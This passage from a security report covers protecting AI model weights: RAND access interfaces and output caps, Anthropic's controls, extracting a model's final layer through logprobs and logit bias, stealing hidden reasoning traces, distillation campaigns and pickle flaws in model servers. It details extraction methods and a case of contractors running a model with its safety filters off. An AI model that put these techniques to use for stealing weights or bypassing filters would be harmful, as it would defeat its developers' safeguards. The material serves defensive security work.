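Level 4 has two more measures that a development team would have to build. One is a program inside the protected environment that continuously tests the environment's isolation by trying to copy itself and contact the internet. The other is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data in a sealed area while working on it. This protects the weights while a server is running the model, which encryption in storage and in transit does not do. Only signed and audited code can decrypt the weights, and that code can output only the model's response. In 2024, confidential computing on AI chips lacked protection against physical attacks, but RAND reported overwhelming agreement among its experts that it was the right next step.

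### Three interfaces to the weights

At level 3, even authorised users can no longer read the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. They have to use an interface that follows one of three designs, or another design that the company's security team considers strong enough.

In the first design, people can call only functions that the security team has reviewed. The function for the public takes text and returns either text or logits, the raw scores the model gives each possible next token. Returning logits is riskier because attackers can use them to recover part of a model.

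Researchers who adjust a model need more than this, so RAND proposes two further functions for trusted staff. The first accepts text in the numerical form that the model uses internally and returns the results of the model's final layer. On another machine, the researcher compares these results with the desired ones and works out how they should change. The second function takes those changes and returns the matching changes for the input. Researchers can therefore do this work without receiving the weights or running their own code on the server.

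The second design lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits how much data can leave it. The server has one connection for uploading code and data and another for results, which in RAND's example carries at most 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. This design suits people who study how a model works internally and can't say in advance which functions they will need.

The third is an isolated network. Engineers can do whatever they want with the weights, but only in a room where the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. The design works because people can carry very little data in their heads or on paper. RAND calls it promising for the most flexible work but expensive and hard to extend to many people. RAND also expects hidden electronics to become harder to detect.

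RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to run arbitrary code with capped output, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to make full copies of the weights. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

### Why one harmless function can leak the whole model

Suppose the first design includes a function that returns a single weight when the caller gives its position. An engineer might add it to check that a model has loaded correctly. One weight is useless to a thief, but a short program can request the first weight, then the second, and so on. A 1 TB model that stores each weight in 16 bits has 500 billion weights. At a million requests a second, the program would copy them all in under six days.

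A function that accepts any loss function has the same flaw, though it's harder to see. A loss function measures how wrong a model's results are as a single number, which training tries to reduce. Training software often lets the loss depend on the weights too, for instance to penalise very large ones. An engineer could therefore submit a loss function that ignores the model's answer and equals one chosen weight, and the server would return that weight. The engineer could also pack several weights into each number, since 32 bits can hold eight 4-bit weights.

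The usual checks are unlikely to flag either function. Both work as their authors intended, so static analysis finds no error and fuzzing causes no crash. A reviewer has to consider everything a caller could collect over thousands or billions of correct calls. RAND's level 5 explicitly requires that the special devices not reveal the weights across all the requests expected in their normal lifetime.

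A safer version of the loading check would compare the file's hash with the expected value and return only "yes" or "no". For training, the security team could provide a short list of loss functions that use only the model's outputs or, as RAND suggests, have researchers calculate the loss elsewhere.

### The output arithmetic

The security of the second design depends entirely on how low its output limit is. RAND suggests keeping total output below, for example, 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes (GB) for a 1 TB model.

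One server at 400 KB an hour is well within this. It sends out about 111 bytes a second, or 3.5 GB a year. (RAND gives the speed as about 100 bits a second, which is probably a slip for bytes, since 111 bytes are 889 bits.)

RAND then suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month. That is 12 GB a year, so a single researcher could exceed the limit for the whole organisation. The quota is also more than the hourly limit allows from one server, which would deliver only about 290 megabytes (MB) a month running day and night.

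A thief also doesn't need to copy the full terabyte. RAND points out that a model still works reasonably well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which shrinks a 1 TB model with 16-bit weights to 250 GB. The table shows how long copying 250 GB would take under each of RAND's example limits.

| Limit | Output per year | Share of a 1 TB model | Time to copy 250 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 71 years |
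| Total of 1% a year (level 3) | 10 GB | 1% | 25 years |
| One researcher at 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 21 years |
| Total of 5% a year (level 4) | 50 GB | 5% | 5 years |
| Fifty researchers at 1 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 5 months |
| Total of 50 GB a month from an isolated network (level 5) | 600 GB | 60% | 5 months |

RAND gives fifty as an example of a limit on the number of accounts with a quota. Fifty employees seem unlikely to plot together, but an attacker who took over the company's login system could use all their accounts. With RAND's limit of 100 people instead, the copy would take two and a half months.

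Larger models would take longer to steal, and the same fifty accounts would need 20 months for a 4 TB model. The theft would be faster if the thief needed only part of the model. Many large models consist of "experts", sections that each handle only some of the input, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. A quarter of 250 GB would take the fifty accounts less than six weeks.

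The figure for level 5 is less generous than it looks, because several people must review everything that leaves the isolated network and such transfers should be rare. A thief would have to get the weights past those reviewers about 50 GB at a time.

### Setting a limit that works

RAND's remedy for most of this is to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, although its example quota doesn't follow this advice. For a 1 TB model, the useful size would be 100 GB, and a limit of 1 percent a year would allow 1 GB for everyone combined. Split among fifty researchers, that is about 1.7 MB a month each, one six-hundredth of the example quota.

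Few research groups could work with so little. A company can set a more practical limit by deciding how long a theft should take and dividing the useful size by that time. If it wants its 100 GB to be safe for ten years, it can let out 10 GB a year, which gives each of fifty researchers about 17 MB a month. It could allow each researcher more if it expects the model to be outdated in three years, or if it reduces the number of accounts.

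A company has to set the total first and then divide it into individual quotas. If it sets only individual quotas, the total rises whenever someone approves another account.

The limit also has to cover every channel through which data leaves the server, including error messages, performance measurements and backups. A researcher who can run any code can write any data into an error message. The limit needs to be enforced on a separate machine, since code on the server might be able to change it. A tester can check both points by uploading a program that sends random data through every available channel as fast as it can, from several accounts at once, and measuring how much gets out in a day.

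Small models are harder to protect with output limits. If the shop's assistant uses a model with seven billion weights, a 4-bit copy takes up 3.5 GB, and a thief could extract it in a year at 400 KB an hour. RAND accepts that output limits may stop being workable if small models gain dangerous capabilities. The shop would do better with the first design, because nobody there needs to run their own code on the weights.

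RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and barely hindered legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to normal work. The level 4 limit gives the sceptics some support, because it covers every network connection, including the one that carries answers to the public. For a 1 TB model, 5 percent a year is about 1.6 KB a second, or roughly 260 words of English, which is enough for 26 simultaneous answers at ten words a second. A company with millions of users would need a great many separate setups, each with its own copy of the weights to guard.

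Output limits also don't protect secrets that take up little space. Under a limit of 400 KB an hour, an employee could send out about 65,000 words of notes each hour on how the company trains its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for such know-how, because RAND found that it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of someone's screen.

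### What Anthropic has adopted

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had security plans in October 2024 that already resembled RAND's level 3 (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers would get tools "without direct access to model weights", and code review combined with approval by several people would end permanent high-level access.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported the controls it had put in place. Employees who need the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically. For repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, the company requires a cryptographic signature on every change and additional reviews of "some changes", and it makes particular teams responsible for critical parts. The company also draws on the SSDF.

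This is close to RAND's rule of two approvers, but "some changes" may not cover all the code that can reach the weights. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. Claude's review would be a poor substitute for a second person's on the weight interface, particularly if Claude had also written the change.

Anthropic described its limits on outgoing data as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. Early in the work, staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems, which also improved their ability to detect attacks. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed these limits first among its notable controls and wrote that they make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect.

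Neither account gives a rate, which is reasonable because a thief who knew the threshold could stay just below it. But without the rate, outsiders can't repeat the arithmetic above for Claude and have to trust that someone at Anthropic has done it using the size of a compressed copy.

Anthropic calls this set of safeguards ASL-3. It covers fewer attackers than RAND's level 3, despite the similar name. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. RAND designed its level 3 interfaces largely to protect against such people. Anthropic's standard would not cover any of the fifty account holders in the calculation.

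*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which would include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three offer Claude through their own cloud services. RAND's level 3 lets a company rent cloud machines but doesn't allow any outside service to access the weights. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person. These controls protect against a rogue employee at a cloud company but are much weaker if the company itself is the attacker.

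Another of RAND's level 3 rules is that a highly capable model should have no separate interface without the usual limits and monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a relevant 2026 incident, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program call a model. They used it for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights. Code that gives contractors access to models needs the same review as the code for the main interface.

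Anthropic has also begun to explore RAND's third design. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier targets, the company wanted to simulate isolated networks on a very small scale to see how much they slowed people down. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them, though without the matching physical security, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

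### The cost to researchers

These designs have little effect on people who only need a model's answers, but they make work harder for people who study or repair the model. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally), fit none of the three designs because they give users the full weights.

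Suppose a hypothetical but realistic model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. A researcher who wants to look at all of them needs 2 MB per token. At 400 KB an hour, the results for one token would take five hours to arrive, and even the generous quota of 1 GB a month would cover only 500 tokens, or about 375 words.

The researcher therefore has to do the analysis on the server and send out only the conclusions. A 100 KB chart fits easily within the hourly limit. But exploratory work often means looking through raw data before knowing what to plot, and every new idea requires another program and another wait. RAND recognises that someone also has to build tools that use the quota sparingly and warn people before they accidentally use it up.

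The experts disagreed most about measures like these, which affect productivity and how colleagues work together. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argues that good interfaces ease the tradeoff between security and productivity, because researchers who can do most of their work through reviewed functions seldom need more direct access.

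That is plausible for routine fine-tuning but less so for novel research, which needs functions that don't exist yet. Each new function requires a security review and, at level 4, a wait of at least a day. Anthropic's prototypes could provide the first real figures on how much time and work this takes, but its October update doesn't include any.

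## Recovering part of a model through its public API

RAND's caps on staff access to weights don't apply to customers, who use a model through its public API, the interface that takes requests from their programs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a customer could recover the whole final layer of two OpenAI models through the API for less than $20. They did this by combining two documented options, without a stolen password or a bug in the code. Each option worked as OpenAI had described, so the fault was in the design.

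### Two useful options

A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 entries. To do this, it gives every entry a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The "logprobs" option returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, so developers could see how probable the model's answer was. The "logit bias" option let developers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to keep a certain word out of the answers.

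Together, the two options let a customer cheaply work out the full list of logits, which neither option returns by itself. The customer adds a large bias to four unlikely tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside the model's most likely token. Converting logits to log probabilities shifts all five scores by the same amount, so the differences between them stay exact. If the customer added 20 to a token's logit and the API reports that token 12 above the most likely one, its original logit was 8 below.

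The customer then moves on to the next four tokens. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimate that one complete list takes about 25,000 calls for a vocabulary of 100,000. They found the same weakness independently.

### How the logits reveal the hidden size

Just before it produces logits, a model has condensed the text so far into a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector. The final layer is a matrix, *W*, that turns this vector into logits:

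*z* = *W* · *g*

Here *g* is the hidden vector, which has *h* numbers, and *z* is the list of logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. *W* is the same for every prompt. Meta's LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size *h* between 4,096 and 8,192. The *h* numbers in *g* determine all 32,000 logits, so the logits can't all vary independently.

A toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of two shows the effect. Suppose its final layer computes the four logits from a hidden vector (*a*, *b*) as *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. A customer sends three prompts and sees only the last four columns of this table:

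| Prompt | Hidden vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The logits for C are twice those for A plus those for B. The logits for every further prompt will also be some mixture of the lists for A and B, so the customer can conclude that the hidden size is two.

The rank of a table is the number of independent lists in it. If the customer collects the logits from *n* prompts in a table *Q*, then *Q* = *W* · *H*, where *H* contains the *n* hidden vectors. The rank of *Q* can't exceed *h*, and it almost always equals *h* once *n* is large enough.

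With real data, rounding errors make every list look slightly independent of the others, so the customer calculates the table's singular values, which measure how much the table varies in each independent direction. For the toy table, they are about 15.1, 3.3 and 0. In a real table, the zeros become tiny numbers, and the hidden size is the number of singular values before the sharpest drop when they are sorted from largest to smallest.

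Carlini and colleagues tested this on six models with public weights, and in five of them the answer was right or off by one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision.

### What the customer gets, and what stays hidden

The same table also yields the final layer, though not exactly. In the toy model, the logits for A and B, written as two columns, equal *W* multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix made of the two hidden vectors. The customer never sees those vectors, so they get only *W* · *G*, where *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that no number of queries can remove this uncertainty completely, because a model with a different final layer and matching changes to its earlier layers would give identical answers.

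The method cannot recover the earlier layers because they contain nonlinear steps, and it relies on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication. The final layer alone is not enough to run a copy of the model. It has about 131 million of the 7 billion weights in the smaller LLaMA model, or 2 percent, and 0.4 percent of the weights in the 65 billion version.

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models:

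| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the final layer only for ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights, and deleted the data afterwards.

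Finlayson and colleagues had no such agreement with OpenAI and published an estimated hidden size of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Their measurements showed a drop between 4,600 and 4,650, but they chose 4,096 because hidden sizes are usually powers of two and corrupted responses would push the measurement up. That is a reasonable guess, though OpenAI didn't always use powers of two, since babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536.

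### The repair

The researchers give the timeline in a web post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had known the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a proof of concept in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that use logprobs and logit bias together. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

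The change makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. With logit bias alone, a customer can still adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token, and work out the logits from the values at which that happens. Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both options cuts the cost by a factor of ten. At ten times their estimate of $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the attack would cost $20,000, which a rival company could easily afford.

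Removing logit bias would have stopped every method known at the time, but developers use it to control what a model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that control and still block the attack. Adding random noise to the logits would also work, but it would make them less useful to honest customers. The company could also cap the number of requests that use logit bias for each prompt, but a cap based on the hidden size would reveal that size.

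Finlayson and colleagues doubted that companies needed to fix anything. The space in which a model's logits lie is a signature that customers can use to check whether a company has quietly changed the model. For example, if the logits change but the space doesn't, the company has probably edited the model's hidden instructions or retrained only part of it. They judged this check more valuable than the secrecy companies lose, since knowing the hidden size doesn't help a competitor build a better model.

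They are probably right that the harm was small, and Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences. But OpenAI had deliberately kept the size of GPT-4 secret, and its API exposed details of this kind without anyone having decided to reveal them. If a company wants customers to be able to check for changes, it can publish a signature on purpose.

### What a design review should ask

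Static analysis and fuzzing would have missed this flaw, just as they would miss a function that returns one weight at a time, because every call works as intended. The secret appears only when thousands of responses are collected in a table, which a testing tool won't do unless someone configures it to.

The design review is the right place to catch this kind of leak, if the reviewers ask what a caller can learn from every combination of parameters over many calls. An API with ten optional parameters has 1,013 combinations of two or more, so a team can't study each one at length. The team can start with the outputs that contain precise numbers, then list every parameter that changes those numbers.

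In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", an option that repeated the prompt in the response. That combination would have made the attack even cheaper because it returned scores for every token of a long prompt at once. Whatever OpenAI's reason for the change, it was a good time to review the other options that work with logprobs.

For the shop's assistant, the review is short because employees need only text. The gateway can accept a question and discard every other parameter.

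| Parameter | Honest use | What many calls could reveal | Decision for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | Judging how firmly the model favours an answer | Details of the model's design, and the final layer if combined with logit bias | Off |
| Logit bias | Blocking unwanted words | The logits, even without logprobs | A fixed list of blocked words on the server |
| Temperature and similar settings | Making answers more or less varied | Possibly the logits | Fixed on the server |

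A company that sells access to its model can't switch off every API feature, but it can test how much the remaining features reveal. Its engineers know the model's true hidden size, so before each release they can run the published method against a test copy of the API and block the release if the method finds the size for less than a set cost. They would have to add new methods to the test as researchers publish them. For example, *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, uses a single API call to identify the number format in which a model calculates its logits.

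The review should also cover anything the server gives a customer and later accepts back. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide these steps from customers. To avoid storing the steps, the companies send them out as encrypted blocks, which the customer's program returns with its next request. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies accepted these blocks in other conversations, from other users and often with other models. This made it easy for customers to switch models mid-conversation, but it also let outsiders recover the hidden text.

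Some developers had published session logs online that contained blocks they couldn't read, and the researchers found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials in those blocks. The attacks stopped working after the researchers told the companies. The researchers recommend tying each block to one user and one conversation, or keeping the reasoning on the server. Anthropic had already limited the blocks from its Claude Fable 5 model so that none of its other models would accept them.

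### Copying a model from its answers

A company can fix every API parameter that leaks information and still lose much of a model's value through its ordinary answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model has different weights and may have a different design, but it gains some of the original's abilities. AI companies routinely distil their own large models to make cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use is disputed.

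In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of these companies' development.

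China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common practice, said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson who had not read the reports attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

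The agencies also call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, so the commerce ministry's main argument is irrelevant to their complaint. They object that the companies got access through resellers that hide who the customer is, proxies known as "transfer stations" that get around regional bans, and subscriptions shared by whole teams. None of these methods appears in Xinhua's report of the ministry's reply.

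The advisory has weaknesses of its own. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but these came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but in that case the advisory's dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

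Such errors cast doubt on the details more than on the general claim, which has other support. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of US models' output to train Chinese models. This shows that the practice is widespread, but not that it is central to any company's work.

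### Why rate caps and account checks fall short

Anthropic has published the most useful figures, although it competes with the companies it accuses. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. The radio station WDEZ reported that Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

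At that peak, each account averaged at most about 860 exchanges a day. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 a day, the same 3,500 accounts would have needed 14 months to collect 151 million exchanges, but a network of 24,000 accounts, the size Anthropic had already reported in February, would have needed only 63 days. The cap would also have obstructed honest developers, whose coding agents can make hundreds of requests during a single task.

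Small campaigns are even harder to stop with query limits. Google reported one that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. If those queries were spread over 1,000 accounts, each account would send only 100, too few for any reasonable limit to catch.

Stricter identity checks make each account more expensive to open, but they don't help much when the account belongs to a reseller. The provider sees one genuine business in a permitted country, while the reseller removes the details of the people using its account. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies also switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

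The agencies therefore recommend looking for patterns across accounts, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and sharing the findings among model providers, cloud companies and resellers. This suits the problem better than a cap on each account. But it requires gateway logs that a team can search across customers, and pooling and keeping customers' questions creates a privacy risk. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from public reports that existing systems of this kind probably detect campaigns only after the copier has the answers.

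The agencies also recommend making responses to suspected copiers less useful for training by subtly altering them. Javaheri and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this works. They tested a published defence that alters a model's answers to spoil any copy trained on them. The defence seemed to work until they trained the copy further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the correct attempts. The copy then did almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, even when the alterations had made the original model 30 percent worse at the task.

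The experiments gave much the same result when companies show only summaries of a model's hidden reasoning. A weak model could expand the summaries into rough versions of the full reasoning, and after reinforcement learning, these were about as useful for training as the original. The experiments used copies with at most 3 billion weights and only mathematics problems, so the results may differ for large models and other tasks. Another difficulty is that, according to the advisory, the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of tampering.

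Refusing to answer questions on whole subjects works better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block cybersecurity questions, and these reportedly stopped a rival from copying its hacking skills. A company can do this for a few dangerous abilities, but it couldn't sell a model that refused questions about mathematics or programming.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is awkward for a lifecycle that blocks releases over serious flaws. Microsoft's current bug bar rates copying a confidential model by querying it as Critical, yet any model that answers questions well can be used to train another. A team can still block a release if the API's parameters reveal weights, because it can fix that flaw. For distillation, it can set a limit on how much a copier should get before someone notices. To test the limit, a colleague could send 100,000 scripted questions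 from 200 test accounts, without warning the staff who monitor the gateway, and count how many answers come back before the staff close the accounts.

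## Vulnerabilities in model servers and gateways

Model servers and gateways have the same flaws as other network software. Taking over the machine that runs a model has therefore often been easier than using linear algebra to recover part of a model, as was done through OpenAI's API. Researchers found that several popular model servers would run code from anyone who could connect to them, and in March 2026 attackers added password-stealing code to a widely used gateway. Most of the controls that would have helped have existed for years and cost little.

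### One unsafe function in six model servers

A large model may not fit on one machine, so a model server often splits the work among several machines that constantly exchange data. Many projects use the messaging library ZeroMQ for this exchange. Its Python version includes a convenient function, recv_pyobj, which receives a message and turns the bytes back into a Python object, such as a list. This conversion is called deserialisation.

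The function relies on pickle, a format built into Python. A pickle contains data and instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries out those instructions as it reads the pickle, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Whoever writes the pickle can therefore run code on the machine that reads it. This is harmless when a program reads its own files, but dangerous when the pickle comes from a stranger.

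In 2024 the firm Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack used recv_pyobj on a network connection that required no login. Oligo then found nearly the same code in five other model servers. It published all the findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

The safe replacement for pickle is a format that can hold only data, such as JSON, which stores numbers, words and lists as plain text, or msgpack, which packs them into fewer bytes. Reading a message in either format doesn't run the sender's code, but a hostile message can still contain false or oversized values, which the server has to check for. Developers must also write their own conversion code for complicated objects, whereas pickle handles almost anything in one line.

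| Model server | CVE number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine as it was; the newer default engine is unaffected |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message, in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 |
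| SGLang | None in 2025 | Incomplete repairs by November 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None | No repair by November 2025 |

NVIDIA's check, called HMAC, uses a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The receiver rejects any message without a valid code made with that key. This blocks attackers who don't have the key, but an attacker who takes over one machine in the group has it and can still send malicious pickles to the rest. The security vendor Corgea has since described two further deserialisation flaws in TensorRT-LLM, and NVIDIA has removed pickle from at least one other part of the program.

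In OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), the vLLM maintainers say they decided not to fix the flaw, though Oligo lists it as fixed. Their reasons were that the repair was "fairly invasive" and the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advised anyone still running that engine across several machines to use a secure network. The discrepancy doesn't matter for most users, but a team that deliberately kept the old engine could read Oligo's list and think an update had protected it.

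The severity ratings conflict too. The Hacker News (2025) gave two scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Oligo called the vLLM flaw critical, but its official score is 8.0, on the assumption that the attacker already has access to a neighbouring network. Oligo cites 9.3 for TensorRT-LLM, but according to NVIDIA's description, reproduced in GCVE (2025), an attacker needs "local access" to the server. These ratings differ mainly because people made different assumptions about who can reach the connection, so a team has to determine this for its own network before applying a bug bar.

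The flaw spread because developers copied code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both projects. Reviewers may well read copied code less carefully because they assume the original developers checked it. A list of banned functions works better than review here because a program can enforce it on every change. The list has to include recv_pyobj as well as pickle, since a developer who calls recv_pyobj uses pickle without typing its name. Fuzzing is a poor fit because it usually looks for crashes, and a server can run an attacker's code without crashing.

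The final review in Microsoft's original SDL included another suitable control, which was to check the product against flaws newly found in similar software. Meta repaired Llama Stack in October 2024, and searching other software for the same function would have taken minutes. Oligo disclosed the flaws in vLLM and TensorRT-LLM seven months later.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. The count is weak evidence of how many model servers were at risk, because ZeroMQ has many other uses. Oligo demonstrated the flaw on two of the servers but reported no real attacks that used it. The company sells a product for detecting such attacks.

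### Thirteen more flaws in SGLang

SGLang's developers list xAI, LinkedIn and Google Cloud among its users. Between March and July 2026, CERT/CC published four notices covering 13 flaws in SGLang, eight of which involved unsafe deserialisation. They were in the code for generating images and other media, a backup system and a script for replaying crash records. Version 0.5.10 fixed the three flaws in the March notice. The other ten had no patch when CERT/CC announced them.

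This illustrates Lipner and Howard's warning that patching individual flaws leaves their cause in place. SGLang's developers had built a defence called SafeUnpickler that read pickles but refused a list of dangerous operations. According to CERT/CC, the list was incomplete, so an attacker could get around it. Pickle can call a vast range of Python functions, and a list of forbidden ones fails if it omits a single dangerous function.

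Another of the July flaws arose because SGLang could fall back on an unsafe way of loading weights from a downloaded file. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes much the same problem in Keras, a popular machine learning library. Keras gained a "safe mode" for loading models but kept the old, vulnerable code so that people could still open old files. An attacker can therefore reach the vulnerable code by supplying a file in the old format. A team that adds a safe loader also needs to test that the server rejects files the loader can't read.

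The July notice also includes a flaw that an ordinary web server couldn't have. SGLang has functions that send a model's weights from one machine to others. If the operator had not set an API key, a stranger could use two of these functions to copy the whole model. RAND's specification requires a security team to review every function that can access the weights, and that review would have caught this flaw.

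The SGLang maintainers have started replacing pickle with msgpack throughout the program. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) notes that the setting that allows pickle between processes was still on by default in mid-July, and tells users to turn it off. Many users won't, because few read the security notices for every component they run.

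### Servers that trust their network

Most of these flaws are dangerous only if outsiders can reach the server, and developers often assumed they couldn't. The best-known example is Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines. Anyone who could connect to machines running Ray could submit a job without logging in. Ray's maker, Anyscale, regarded the missing login as a design choice, because Ray was meant to run inside a trusted network.

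Some users had nevertheless left Ray open to the internet. In 2024 Oligo reported attacks, which it called ShadowRay, on these systems. The attackers used the machines' expensive AI chips to mine cryptocurrency.

A login adds work and does little on a truly closed network, so Anyscale had a point. But the network can change after the person who chose the software has left, and whoever changes it needs to know that the software depends on the network being closed. The threat model should therefore state this assumption in a form that someone can check, such as "only the four machines in this group can reach the job interface", and name the person responsible for keeping it true. A tester can then check it by trying to connect from a machine outside the group.

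Developers can also make the software safe by default. For example, a server can accept connections only from its own machine until the operator sets a key, and refuse to start if someone opens it to the network without one. By contrast, part of SGLang's media generation system by default listens on every network the machine belongs to, according to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026).

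The same kind of problem recurs. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) describes a flaw from October in LMCache, a program that saves a model's intermediate results for reuse. The flaw puts users at risk when they run the LMCache server on an address that other machines can reach.

Corgea argues that messages between the parts of a model server should get the same trust-boundary review as requests from the public. If the shop later spreads its model over three machines, the connections among them will need their own rule and their own row in its trust-boundary table.

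### Two sets of flaws in Triton

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server runs models built with any of the major AI frameworks. In 2025, researchers from two security firms reported two sets of serious flaws in it, one in its design and the other in how it handles web requests.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes design flaws in how Triton handles shared memory. To save time, a client can have Triton read its inputs from a named block of shared memory instead of sending them over the network. Triton's Python component uses another block for its own internal messages. That block has a long, unpredictable name that outsiders shouldn't know, but one error message included it in full. When a client asked to use the block with that name, Triton didn't check whether it belonged to the client or to Triton itself. An attacker could therefore read and change the internal messages and, from there, potentially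 take over the server.

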